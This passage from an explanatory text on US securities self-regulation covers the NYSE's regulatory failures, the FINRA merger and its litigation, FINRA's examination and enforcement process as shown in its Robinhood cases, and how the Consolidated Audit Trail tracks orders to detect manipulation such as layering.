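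This was the exchange's second such failure. In 1999, after some independent floor brokers had run illegal trading schemes, the SEC ordered the NYSE to improve its policing of everyone on the floor, including specialists. In 2005, the SEC censured the exchange and required an outside audit of its regulation of floor traders every two years through 2011. The exchange set aside $20 million for the audits, so the SEC did not seek a civil penalty. In the 2005 order, the SEC also stated that an SRO has no excuse under section 19(g) if it knew, or should have known, that its systems were materially inadequate for the resources it had.

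The NASD had left committees of dealers to handle its dealers' convention. The SEC's account of the NYSE describes more ordinary failures: badly chosen thresholds, thin sampling, and departments that each assumed another was doing the full investigation. These failures favored members without any need for them to interfere.

Cases against individuals were less successful. Federal prosecutors charged 15 specialists with making an estimated $20 million illegally, according to The New York Sun's *Fifteen Traders Charged With Improper Trading*, and the SEC brought proceedings against 20. A 2009 SEC decision found that several of the 20 had broken the exchange's rules but cleared them of fraud.

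A dispute over pay had meanwhile drawn attention to the exchange's board. In August 2003, the NYSE disclosed that its chairman and chief executive, Richard Grasso, would receive $139.5 million in accumulated pay and benefits. The directors responsible for his pay included executives of firms that the exchange regulated, which gave him a reason not to upset those firms. Grasso resigned in September, and New York's attorney general sued to recover much of the money but lost in 2008. In December 2003, the SEC approved a new structure in which every director except the chief executive was independent of member firms and listed companies, and a chief regulatory officer reported to a committee of those directors.

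### From club to company

Members still owned the NYSE under its new board until March 2006, when it merged with Archipelago, a listed electronic rival, and they exchanged their seats for cash and shares in the new NYSE Group. Exchanges in Philadelphia and on the Pacific coast had also already converted from clubs to shareholder-owned companies, a change known as demutualization. They said it would help them raise capital and respond faster to competitors.

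Demutualization weakened one conflict of interest, since members no longer controlled the exchange as its owners and limits on shareholdings prevented any one of them from buying back control. But it added another, because the exchange now had to earn profits for shareholders and regulation is mostly a cost. The SEC worried that a shareholder-owned exchange would spend too little on regulation or use fines to raise revenue. However, the NYSE had no outside shareholders during the specialist scandal, so an exchange can neglect its rules even without a profit motive.

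Competition for orders made both problems worse. A broker can choose where to send an order, and some broker-dealers run electronic systems that match orders. An exchange therefore has a reason to be lenient with a member that brings it a lot of trading and strict with one that runs a rival market. When Nasdaq planned a new quotation system around 2000, operators of electronic systems complained that they would have to show their best prices through a competitor whose parent, the NASD, also regulated them. The SEC made the NASD build an alternative.

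By contrast, the National Stock Exchange, a much smaller market, depended on a single member for about 47 percent of its transaction charges in 2003. The SEC later found that until 2004 the exchange had not checked whether its dealers were trading ahead of customers, and that it had missed hundreds of thousands of such trades. This is what one would expect if dependence on one member caused the neglect, but it doesn't prove that it did.

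### The options in the SEC's 2004 release

In November 2004, after these scandals and conversions, the SEC asked for comments on whether to keep the SRO system. It set out seven possibilities.

| Option | Who would regulate firms | Who would regulate trading | A drawback the SEC identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system, with more independent boards and more disclosure | Each SRO | Each SRO | Conflicts would shrink but persist, as would duplicate rulebooks |
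| Put regulation and the market in separate subsidiaries | Each SRO's regulatory subsidiary | The same subsidiary | The regulator would still belong to a competing business |
| Hybrid | One SRO for all firms | Mainly each exchange | Some rules concern both firms and trading |
| Competing hybrid | Several SROs, among which firms could choose | Mainly each exchange | Firms could move to a more lenient regulator |
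| Single industry SRO | One SRO | The same SRO | It would depend on members' money and could become unresponsive |
| Single non-industry regulator | One private body whose board the SEC appoints | The same body | It would have less industry expertise |
| Direct regulation | The SEC | The SEC | High public cost and less industry input |

If firms could switch regulators freely under the competing hybrid model, a firm facing charges could move to another one. The SEC suggested limiting how often firms could switch, but acknowledged that this would also reduce the benefits of competition.

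The model for the non-industry regulator was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors after their profession's self-regulation had failed. A securities version would have been far bigger. The SROs spent more than $2.4 billion in 2003, including the cost of running markets, while the accounting board planned to collect $101 million in fees for 2004. On direct regulation, the SEC cited its experience regulating brokers who had stayed out of the NASD before 1983. It had concluded that it could not handle the detailed work and had asked Congress to end the program. That experience is relevant, but it shows only what the SEC could do with the staff and budget it had then.

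### What moved to FINRA and what stayed

The NASD had long favored a hybrid, according to an SEC notice (2007). In November 2006, the NASD and NYSE Group announced a merger that came close to one. The NYSE's staff and powers for regulating member firms would move to the NASD. The combined body would examine all firms that dealt with the public, license their staff, and run arbitration of customers' disputes. Under contract, it would also monitor trading for Nasdaq, the American Stock Exchange and the International Securities Exchange. The SEC (2007) approved the necessary by-laws on July 26, 2007, and FINRA began work four days later.

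According to the SEC's announcement of the decision, NYSE Regulation, the exchange's regulatory subsidiary, kept its oversight of trading on the NYSE. This division of work looks odd given the specialist cases. In 2001, examiners from the exchange's member-firm department found that one specialist had traded ahead 94 times in a single stock in one day. They reported it to the market surveillance department, which failed to investigate promptly. The merger moved the examiners' function to FINRA and left market surveillance with the exchange, which had reorganized that department by then.

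Supporters of the merger wanted to end the cost and confusion of two rulebooks with conflicting interpretations. One opponent replied that only about 170 firms answered to both regulators. Others objected to losing a second regulator that might notice what the first had missed. Of the 72 people and organizations that wrote to the SEC, 44 urged it to reject the by-laws and 17 supported them. According to a later SEC notice (2007), firms that belonged only to the NYSE also had to join FINRA, with a 60-day grace period.

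### One firm, one vote

Many of the objections came from small firms and concerned their votes. Under the NASD's old by-laws, each member firm had one vote for nearly every seat on the board, whatever the firm's size. The new board had 23 seats at first. Eleven went to public governors, ten to people from the industry, and one each to the chief executives of the NASD and NYSE Regulation. Members elected only seven of the industry governors:

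- Firms with up to 150 registered staff elected three.
- Firms with 151 to 499 elected one.
- Firms with 500 or more elected three.

The two merging organizations appointed the rest of the original board, and after a three-year transition the board itself would fill the appointed seats. Critics called this a "self-perpetuating" club. The NASD answered that small firms would have three guaranteed seats instead of one, and that each firm would keep an equal vote on future by-law changes. The SEC held that the Exchange Act's fair representation requirement does not entitle members to vote for every director. It had already accepted exchanges whose members chose 20 percent of the board, and FINRA's members would choose about 30 percent.

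In *Remarks*, Cook (2017), speaking as FINRA's chief executive, denied that the merger had ended true self-regulation. He pointed out that people from outside the industry had already held a majority on the NASD's board for at least ten years. This is a fair point about who sat on the board, but it does not answer the small firms' complaint, which was about who chose it. Before the merger, they could vote for the public governors as well as their own.

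### The $35,000 payment and the Standard lawsuit

The by-laws needed the members' approval, and the NASD offered each firm a one-time payment of $35,000 if the merger went through. With almost 5,100 member firms, this came to nearly $180 million. In the proxy statement asking members for their votes, the NASD said it could not pay more. As a tax-exempt body, it could not distribute its assets to members. It said it could pay them only out of the savings it expected from the merger, and that $35,000 was the most the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was likely to approve in time. The members voted in favor in early 2007.

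Standard Investment Chartered, a small California broker-dealer, sued the NASD and its officers, alleging that the statement about the limit was false. Standard and another critic estimated the members' equity in the NASD at as much as $300,000 per firm. A court sealed the IRS's letter on the payment, but one of Standard's lawyers said at a 2009 hearing that the letter would have allowed a further $35,000 to $76,000 per firm, according to Fortune's *Mary Schapiro's skeletons in the closet* (2012). If so, the members together missed out on between $180 million and $390 million. This estimate relies on one side's reading of the sealed letter.

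Before approving the by-laws, the SEC had asked the NASD to justify its statement and found the answer sufficient for Exchange Act purposes. The SEC later clarified, in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; National Association of Securities Dealers, Inc* (2008), that it had not definitively decided whether the proxy statement was misleading under state law and did not intend its finding to bind a court deciding that question.

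No court decided that question. In March 2010, a federal judge in New York ruled that the NASD and its officers were absolutely immune from the suit. Immunity depended on whether the conduct was incident to the exercise of regulatory power, not on whether the conduct was proper, according to Hamilton's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Creation of FINRA* (2010). The Second Circuit agreed in *Standard Investment Chartered v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (2011). It reasoned that an SRO's by-laws fall within its delegated rulemaking authority, and that the merger could not happen without amending them. According to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court smacks down B-D's suit against Finra*, Standard asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the merger was not a protected regulatory function, but the Court refused.

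Courts first granted SROs this immunity for disciplinary proceedings, where a regulator needs to be able to punish a firm without being sued by it. They then extended it to other work that a government agency might otherwise do. Nafday describes how the federal appeals court in Atlanta took a narrower view of that category in 2007. In the Standard case, courts applied the broader view even to a disputed financial claim that the NASD made to its own members to win their votes. Those members had no practical way to leave. The SEC had left the question of state law to the courts, which held that the NASD could not be sued for damages over the claim.

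### Contracts and Rule 17d-2 plans

Exchanges remain SROs with a duty to enforce their rules, but they pass much of that work to FINRA. They can do so in two ways, and the difference matters when the work is done badly.

SEC Rule 17d-2 governs the plans by which SROs divide common tasks under section 17(d). Once the SEC approves a plan, an SRO that has given up a task is no longer legally responsible for it. The SEC's *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2007) approved such a plan between the NASD, the NYSE and NYSE Regulation on the same day that the SEC approved the merger by-laws. If FINRA misses a firm's violation of a rule covered by a plan, FINRA is responsible for the failure.

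A regulatory services agreement is an ordinary contract in which an exchange pays FINRA to do work such as searching its trading data for manipulation. The exchange keeps its duty under section 19(g), so if FINRA's analysts set an alert threshold too high and miss a scheme, the SEC can charge the exchange, even though none of its own staff handled the data. The exchange must therefore supervise FINRA's work and keep enough expertise to do so.

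The SEC sometimes requires an exchange to give up a task. In 2001, it let the Pacific Exchange use Archipelago's electronic market for its share trading, but the market's owner also controlled Wave Securities, a broker-dealer that was a member of the exchange. The SEC therefore required a different SRO to take the lead in examining Wave.

Contracts are easier to reverse than mergers. In 2010 the NYSE hired FINRA to carry out the market surveillance that the exchange had kept in the 2007 merger, and it took part of the work back at the start of 2016.

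## How FINRA examines and disciplines a firm: the Robinhood cases

FINRA oversees Robinhood Financial, an online broker. It charges no commissions and earns most of its revenue by sending customers' orders to market makers and other firms that pay for them, according to Seward & Kissel's *FINRA Settles with Robinhood for Record Fine* (2021). A sister firm, Robinhood Securities, clears its trades by arranging the exchange of shares and money after each sale. FINRA settled with Robinhood Financial in June 2021 and with both firms in March 2025.

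### Risk ratings and examinations

Federal law requires FINRA to examine a new member within six months of admitting it. After that, the interval depends on how much risk FINRA thinks the firm poses. In 2026, FINRA extended the longest interval from four years to six for certain lower-risk firms. FINRA examines about 1,000 firms a year, or just under a third of its membership, according to Reese in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency*. Between examinations, FINRA monitors each firm's risk and can schedule the next one earlier.

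In a routine examination, FINRA staff read the firm's written supervisory procedures, which set out who checks what, and test whether employees follow them. A for-cause examination is narrower and starts from a specific warning, such as a tip, a series of complaints or the dismissal of a broker for misconduct.

A routine examination can test how a broker such as Robinhood approves customers for options trading. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. An inexperienced customer can quickly lose a lot of money on them, so a broker must check that they suit the customer. Robinhood left most of this work to software it called "option account approval bots". From December 2017, the bots approved thousands of customers who did not meet the firm's own criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs. An examiner could have found this by comparing a sample of approved accounts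 with the answers those customers had given.

Under its four-year limit, FINRA was due to examine Robinhood at least once between September 2016, when the earliest failures in the 2021 settlement began, and the settlement. FINRA did not mention such an examination when it announced the settlement. Either examiners missed the problems, or they found some and did not get them fixed.

After an examination, FINRA can close the matter, send a cautionary action letter or refer the firm to its Enforcement Department. The letter is an informal warning, but FINRA can use it against the firm later. Enforcement seldom starts cases itself and relies mostly on referrals from examiners, investigators and the staff who search trading data, according to *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026). FINRA commissioned the review from Eckert, a law professor, and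 Paredes, a former SEC commissioner.

### Documents and testimony under Rule 8210

FINRA's main investigative power comes from Rule 8210, which requires member firms and the people who work for them to hand over documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. The duty continues for two years after a person leaves the industry. Refusing is itself a violation, and an individual who ignores a request altogether is usually barred from the industry. FINRA can therefore enforce its demands without going to court, whereas the SEC has to ask a federal judge to enforce a subpoena.

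A firm that considers a demand excessive cannot take it to a judge either. FINRA now requires a manager to approve requests, and in non-urgent cases Enforcement staff call the firm first to discuss what they want. FINRA has also created a way to challenge requests, but Eckert and Paredes proposed having a neutral decision-maker, such as a hearing officer or former judge, rule on the challenges. To discourage delaying tactics, a firm would first have to take its objection up to the head of Enforcement and might have to pay a fee. They accepted that FINRA may want to see how its other changes work before creating such a forum.

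Rule 8210 does not apply to people outside the industry. Robinhood paid social media influencers to promote its app, and some of their posts were misleading. FINRA could demand Robinhood's records of the posts, but it could not compel an influencer with no position at a member firm to testify. The records were also incomplete because Robinhood had not retained the posts properly.

### The notice of likely charges

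Once Enforcement staff think they have a case, they tell the firm which charges they expect to recommend, usually in a call and then in a letter. Lawyers call this a Wells notice, after John Wells, who chaired the committee that proposed the practice to the SEC in 1972. Except in urgent cases, the firm has 30 days to argue in writing that the charges are wrong or the proposed penalty is too high. It can also ask to meet Enforcement's leaders.

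Most firms then negotiate a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent (AWC). The firm accepts FINRA's findings and sanctions, usually without admitting or denying the charges, and gives up its rights to a hearing and an appeal. FINRA publishes the result. An AWC limits the firm's costs, settles the wording of the findings, and spares FINRA a hearing that could take years and that it might lose.

The Office of Disciplinary Affairs, whose staff work separately from Enforcement, must approve every settlement and complaint. FINRA's rules give authority over settlements to the National Adjudicatory Council, the appeals body made up of brokers and people from outside the industry, but the council delegated that authority to the office many years ago. As a result, FINRA's staff can investigate a firm, negotiate its penalty and make the penalty final without anyone outside the staff reviewing the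 terms. Eckert and Paredes recommended that FINRA reconsider the delegation.

### The June 2021 settlement

On June 30, 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood Financial $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. This was the largest financial penalty in FINRA's history. Besides the options approvals, FINRA's findings fell into three main groups.

Since September 2016, Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information about how much cash they had, how much they could lose on certain options trades, and whether they were trading on margin (with borrowed money). One customer, who had turned margin off, died by suicide in June 2020. He wrote in a note that he did not understand how he could have used margin. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance. Thousands of other customers together lost more than $7 million because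 of the firm's misstatements.

Robinhood had also failed to supervise its technology. On March 2 and 3, 2020, its website and app shut down during extreme market movements, and customers could not reach their accounts. The firm had an emergency plan but did not use it, because the plan covered only events that affected its physical premises. Some customers each lost tens of thousands of dollars in the outages, and more than $5 million of the restitution was for losses from the outages.

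Finally, between January 2018 and December 2020, Robinhood failed to report tens of thousands of written customer complaints to FINRA, mainly because a company policy wrongly exempted certain categories. Some of these complaints were about the false information and the outages. Complaint reports are one of FINRA's main early warnings, so failing to file them also made the firm's other violations harder to detect. FINRA did not say what prompted its investigation, but the March 2020 outage was obvious to every customer who tried to trade.

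FINRA had already fined Robinhood $1.25 million in December 2019 for failing to ensure that customers' orders got the best available prices. So its staff had been investigating one part of the firm's business while the failures in other parts continued. The 2021 settlement came almost five years after the first misleading statements, 16 months after the outage and a year after the customer's death. The 2021 fine was about 6 percent of the Robinhood group's 2020 revenue of $959 million.

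FINRA did not mention any certification that Robinhood had to make afterwards when it announced the settlement. But a later consent order from the State of Tennessee refers to improvements in support and in how the mobile platform worked, some of which Robinhood had agreed to in the AWC.

### The March 2025 settlement

On March 7, 2025, FINRA fined the two Robinhood firms $26 million and ordered Robinhood Financial to pay $3.75 million in restitution over a practice called collaring. A market order tells a broker to trade at whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept. Robinhood converted some market orders into limit orders and did not explain this properly. Suppose a customer places a market order to buy a share trading at $20, and Robinhood turns it into an order to pay no more than $21. If the price jumps to $21.50, the order fails. The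 customer tries again and pays $22, without knowing why the first order failed.

More than 8.7 million such orders went unfilled or were canceled between August 2016 and June 2021, according to Willkie (2025), a law firm. Customers lost at least $3.75 million, an average of about 43 cents an order, although the losses fell on those who tried again and got a worse price. A customer who lost a few dollars this way had little reason to complain and was unlikely to identify the cause.

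FINRA also found that:

- Both firms had inadequate controls against money laundering, and so failed to detect or report suspicious transfers, manipulative trading and hackers' takeovers of customers' accounts.
- Robinhood Financial had opened thousands of accounts without properly verifying who the customers were.
- Robinhood Securities had ignored warnings about delays in its clearing system, which then slowed severely during the trading surge of January 2021.
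- Robinhood Securities had filed inaccurate or incomplete trading data with regulators.

The firms had reported some of the problems to FINRA themselves. As a condition of the settlement, they agreed to certify that they had fixed the problems described in the AWC. A firm is answerable for a false certification, but the certification is the firm's own claim, so FINRA has to examine the firm again to find out whether the fixes work. That follow-up matters for Robinhood because FINRA had also faulted its customer identification program in the 2021 settlement.

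The delay was even longer this time. In a statement published by The Wealth Advisor, Robinhood called the matters historical and said many dated back as far as 2014. The violations at Robinhood Financial continued until September 2023, according to SteelEye's *Robinhood Fine*. Collaring went on throughout the period covered by the first settlement, but FINRA ordered no restitution for it until almost four years after it ended. The $26 million fine was less than 1 percent of the group's 2024 revenue of about $2.95 billion.

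### The hearing panel and the National Adjudicatory Council

If Robinhood had refused to settle, Enforcement could have filed a complaint with FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers. The firm would have had 25 days to answer, and Enforcement would then have had to let the firm inspect documents from the investigation. The hearing resembles a trial without a jury, in which witnesses testify under oath and are cross-examined. A hearing officer and two industry panelists decide by majority vote whether Enforcement has shown that the violations more likely than not occurred.

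Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council within 25 days, and the council can take up a case on its own. It has up to 15 members, most from outside the industry, including at least three who represent the public. Appealing is risky for the firm because the council can also raise the penalty. Any member of FINRA's board can then have the full board review the case before it goes to the SEC.

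A large company can afford all this. Small firms' executives complain that FINRA targets them because they lack the money and influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). Eckert and Paredes did not examine that claim, but they acknowledged that practical constraints can keep a firm from contesting a case. They concluded that the Wells process is especially important for this reason, because it may be the firm's only real chance to argue its side.

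### The Sanction Guidelines

The council publishes Sanction Guidelines, which list common violations and recommend a range of fines and suspensions for each. Since 2022, they have set separate ranges for small firms and for midsize and large ones, and for some serious violations the range for bigger firms has no upper limit. A panel then adjusts the penalty based on how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was deliberate, whether the firm concealed it, how much customers lost, and whether the firm has broken similar rules before. The panel can go above or below the recommended range if it explains why.

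The number of violations can matter as much as the range. If one software error affects 10,000 orders, staff could charge a single failure of supervision or many separate violations, and the recommended totals would be very different. Eckert and Paredes therefore want Enforcement to tell a settling firm how it counted the violations and applied the guidelines.

Eckert and Paredes also addressed the use of past settlements as precedents. A firm may accept a high fine to end a case quickly, and staff may then cite that fine in the next negotiation. Over time, fines could rise well above the guidelines without any panel approving the increase. They recommended that earlier settlements not be the main justification for exceeding a published range, and that FINRA record and periodically review all departures from the ranges. FINRA's internal procedures now explicitly apply the guidelines to settlements.

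### Enforcement figures

At the end of 2025, FINRA had 3,184 member firms, down from 3,394 in 2021 and almost 5,100 at the time of the merger. During 2025, 163 firms left and 98 joined, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. But the number of individual brokers grew. More than half of them (331,802) were also registered as investment advisers, so there were fewer than 664,000 brokers in total.

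FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the following figures for 2020 to 2024. Disgorgement means giving up profits from a violation, and restitution means compensating customers who lost money.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
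| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

FINRA bars people far more often than it expels firms. The number of bars fell by about a quarter over these years, but fines show no clear trend because a few large cases dominate the totals. Robinhood's $57 million fine was more than half of the total for 2021.

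The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the 552 in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Its figures are not comparable with FINRA's because FINRA also includes minor rule violations and cases it resolved for exchanges. By the law firm's count, fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, and Robinhood paid about a third of the 2025 total. Restitution fell from $23 million to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10.

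### What FINRA cannot do

FINRA cannot prosecute crimes, so it passes evidence of them to prosecutors. It sent 1,369 referrals about market abuse to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement in 2024, down from 1,781 in 2020.

FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines. In 2000, a NASD hearing panel found that John Fiero and his firm, Fiero Brothers, had manipulated share prices. The panel expelled the firm, barred Fiero and fined them $1 million. When they did not pay, the NASD sued them in New York's state courts. It won at first, but the state's highest court dismissed the case in 2008 because only federal courts could hear it. The Fieros then asked a federal court to declare that FINRA had no right to sue for the money.

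In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), the Second Circuit agreed with them. The Exchange Act expressly lets the SEC go to court to enforce its penalties but gives SROs no such right, and the court concluded that Congress had left this out deliberately. FINRA also relied on a 1990 rule change in which the NASD announced it would sue over unpaid fines. The NASD had filed this as a change to an existing policy, a type of filing that takes effect without SEC approval. The court held that it was a substantive new rule, so it had never properly taken effect.

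FINRA can still suspend or expel a member that does not pay a fine. That threat works well against Robinhood, which would lose its business, but it has little effect on someone who has left the industry or been barred for life. The people who commit the worst violations may therefore find it easiest to ignore a fine.

### FINRA Forward

In spring 2025, FINRA began FINRA Forward, a broad review of its rules and operations. Robinhood and other firms commented on the rules that June. FINRA has since dropped its requirement that frequent day traders keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. The new standard is based on their market exposure during the day. FINRA also raised the limit on business gifts to $300 (FINRA, 2026).

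The program puts more emphasis on fixing problems without formal discipline. FINRA gives firms "report cards" based on the data its own surveillance staff use, so that the firms can find and correct errors themselves. Under its expanded Rapid Remediation program, it also alerts firms to possible systemic problems, for example in their trade reports, and lets them fix them without an enforcement case. FINRA's data requests to firms also fell by 12 percent in 2025, and one common kind of request for trading records fell by more than half.

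Enforcement has changed too. Firms now get an introductory meeting when staff refer a case, an update at least every 90 days, and a meeting about the evidence before any formal notice of charges, according to FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026). A pilot program encourages firms to report and investigate their own violations. FINRA has also put examinations, surveillance and enforcement in one department, and its chief executive now takes part in enforcement decisions. Previously, the chief executive normally stayed out of individual cases until they were resolved, partly because the board might later hear them on appeal. Eckert and Paredes thought the benefits outweighed that risk. But the change brings decisions about cases closer to a board that member firms help to elect.

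Lawyers who defend brokers have welcomed the changes. The law firm Bressler (2026) praised the regular updates and observed that experienced lawyers could already get some of the other concessions, so the main benefit was consistency. Not everyone in the industry is satisfied. At a House hearing in March 2026, the head of the Bond Dealers of America said lawmakers should watch whether the program produced real rule changes or only consultations (Waddell, 2026, *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*).

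Investor advocates have been much more critical. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent customers in disputes with brokers, told the same hearing that FINRA was on a "path towards securities industry appeasement". It had earlier objected to FINRA's plan to return $50 million to member firms while firms owed customers more than $75 million in awards won between 2019 and 2023, according to *Plaintiff’s Bar Urges FINRA To Reject Industry’s Arbitration Recs*.

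The fall in disciplinary actions could mean that firms are fixing problems sooner or that FINRA is overlooking more of them, so it does not settle this argument. Eckert and Paredes suggested that FINRA publish the number and type of matters it resolves through Rapid Remediation, which would help outsiders judge. They based their own review on interviews and professional judgment and did not analyze case data, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

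One of Eckert and Paredes's proposals could have changed the second Robinhood case. FINRA has no fixed time limit for bringing charges, although the SEC can overturn a case if the delay made it inherently unfair. Eckert and Paredes recommended adopting the federal time limits for charges based on federal securities law and suggested about five years for most others, with exceptions for continuing violations and for firms that agree to extend the deadline. Time limits would give firms more certainty, and witnesses' memories fade. But in March 2025, a five-year limit would have barred charges over orders collared before March 2020 unless an exception applied, and Robinhood had been collaring orders since August 2016.

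## The Consolidated Audit Trail and the data behind market surveillance

FINRA examines just under a third of its members each year, but its surveillance staff search data from every trading day. A list of completed trades shows who bought, who sold and at what price. It leaves out orders that traders changed or canceled, and some kinds of manipulation consist mostly of such orders.

### A scheme that leaves a single trade

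In layering, a trader places orders it does not intend to fill, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose the best bid for a share is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.02 on both Exchange A and Exchange B. A trader who owns 2,000 shares uses one broker to offer them on Exchange A at $20.05. The trader uses a second broker to enter three buy orders on Exchange B, each for 10,000 shares, at $19.99, $19.98 and $19.97. Other traders' software responds to the apparent demand by raising its bids. When the price reaches $20.05, someone buys the 2,000 shares on Exchange A. The trader then cancels all three buy orders, and the price falls back.

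The trader has made $100 more than by selling at the original bid, and can repeat the trick many times a day. Exchange A has a record of one ordinary sale, and Exchange B has a record of canceled orders. But honest market makers also cancel orders constantly as prices move, and the trader made no sale on Exchange B that would suggest a motive. Neither broker knows about the other. Even a complete list of trades from both exchanges would contain only the sale. To find the scheme, an analyst needs the orders from both exchanges, in sequence, and a way to tell that they came from the same customer.

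### From blue sheets to OATS

For decades, the SEC and the SROs requested trading information from broker-dealers on forms called blue sheets, after the color of the paper. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), they moved to an electronic version in the late 1980s and still use it. A firm that receives a request returns the price, size and date of each trade, along with the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. Blue sheets cover only completed trades, so the three orders on Exchange B would not appear in them.

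The exchanges also kept their own records. By 1992, the NYSE could reconstruct the sequence of trades in each of its stocks and identify the firms and floor brokers involved. The NASD built its Order Audit Trail System (OATS) under its 1996 settlement with the SEC. OATS recorded orders as well as trades, at first only in Nasdaq stocks. It later expanded to shares traded off the exchanges and, in 2011, to all exchange-listed stocks. A group of options exchanges built a similar system after settling with the SEC in 2000.

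FINRA supplemented OATS with data from the exchanges that hired it to monitor their trading. This gave it a partial view across markets, but combining the sources was slow and prone to error. Two systems might describe the same order in different formats or lack a common identifier to link their records. OATS also did not identify the customer behind an order, so FINRA could not tell from it that two brokers were acting for the same trader.

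### The flash crash and Rule 613

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At its low, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Judge Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, cites an estimate that the crash destroyed nearly $1 trillion of market value. To explain the crash, regulators had to assemble records from many trading venues. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their full account on September 30, almost five months later.

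The SEC proposed a single audit trail on May 26, 2010, according to its page *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. That was 20 days after the crash, so work on the idea must have begun earlier. The SEC adopted Rule 613 in July 2012. It ordered the SROs to write a joint plan for the system and submit it for approval, rather than building the system itself.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers shares and listed options but not futures. In their account of the flash crash, regulators gave a central role to a large automated sale of stock index futures. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with layering orders in that same futures market on the day of the crash. The CAT would have sped up reconstructing the share trading, but it would not have contained Sarao's orders.

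The SEC approved the SROs' plan in November 2016, and in January 2017 the SROs chose a technology company, Thesys, to build the system. The exchanges were due to start reporting that November, but the system was not ready and they started a year late. In early 2019, the SROs replaced Thesys with FINRA, which set up a subsidiary, FINRA CAT, for the work. Broker-dealers began reporting in phases in 2020, and FINRA retired OATS in September 2021. The SROs declared the CAT fully implemented in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule. FINRA is now both one of the SROs that govern the system and the parent of the contractor they pay to run it.

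### How the CAT follows an order

A firm reports to the CAT each time it receives an order, passes it on, changes it, cancels it or fills it. Suppose a customer tells Broker 1 to buy 1,000 shares, Broker 1 sends the order to Broker 2, and Broker 2 sends it to an exchange. The two brokers and the exchange each give the order their own number. When a firm passes the order on, both the sender and the recipient report the transfer, with details that let FINRA CAT connect the two reports. FINRA CAT then links all the reports on the order under one identifier, so an analyst can follow it from the customer's instruction to the trade or cancellation.

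Each customer also has a code, the CAT Customer ID, which stays the same across brokers. In the layering example, an analyst could use it to see that the sale on Exchange A and the canceled orders on Exchange B came from one trader.

Putting events in order requires accurate clocks. Under FINRA's rules, a broker-dealer must keep most of its clocks within 50 milliseconds of the national time standard, and those it uses only for manual orders within one second. The SEC has proposed putting the same tolerances in a federal rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

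If one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their time stamps for the same instant differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for a computer to place and cancel many orders. The links between reports help establish the sequence of events, because an exchange cannot receive an order before the broker sends it, but the sequence of two unrelated orders from different brokers may remain uncertain.

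The CAT does not operate in real time. For a trade on a Monday, firms must report by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and FINRA CAT must tell them about errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to send corrections, and regulators get the corrected, linked version six days after the trade. The system is therefore suited to finding and reconstructing misconduct afterward, while the exchanges rely on their own data to intervene during the day.

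The plan projected that the CAT would take in about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion, or roughly 610 billion per trading day. Much of the growth in market activity has come from options, where market makers continually update quotes on very many contracts. The national feed of options prices carried about 8.8 billion quotes on the median day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion on the median day in March 2025.

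### Why it is hard to falsify

Brokerage firms' trading systems generate the data for CAT reports as they handle orders. When an order passes from one business to another, both report the transfer. If Broker 1 reports sending an exchange an order for 1,000 shares and the exchange reports receiving an order for 100, or no order at all, FINRA CAT flags the mismatch as an error. To hide the order, Broker 1 would need the exchange to leave it out too. The exchange has no obvious reason to help, and its records of the resulting trades would still have to agree with those of the firms on the other side. Most mismatches are presumably mistakes, but the same check makes it risky to omit an order deliberately.

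This protection is weaker where only one party makes a record. When a customer telephones an order to a broker, the exchange cannot tell when the call took place. A broker could buy for itself at 10:00, record the customer's 9:58 order as arriving at 10:01, and appear to have done nothing wrong. Investigators would need the telephone records to show that the customer's order came first.

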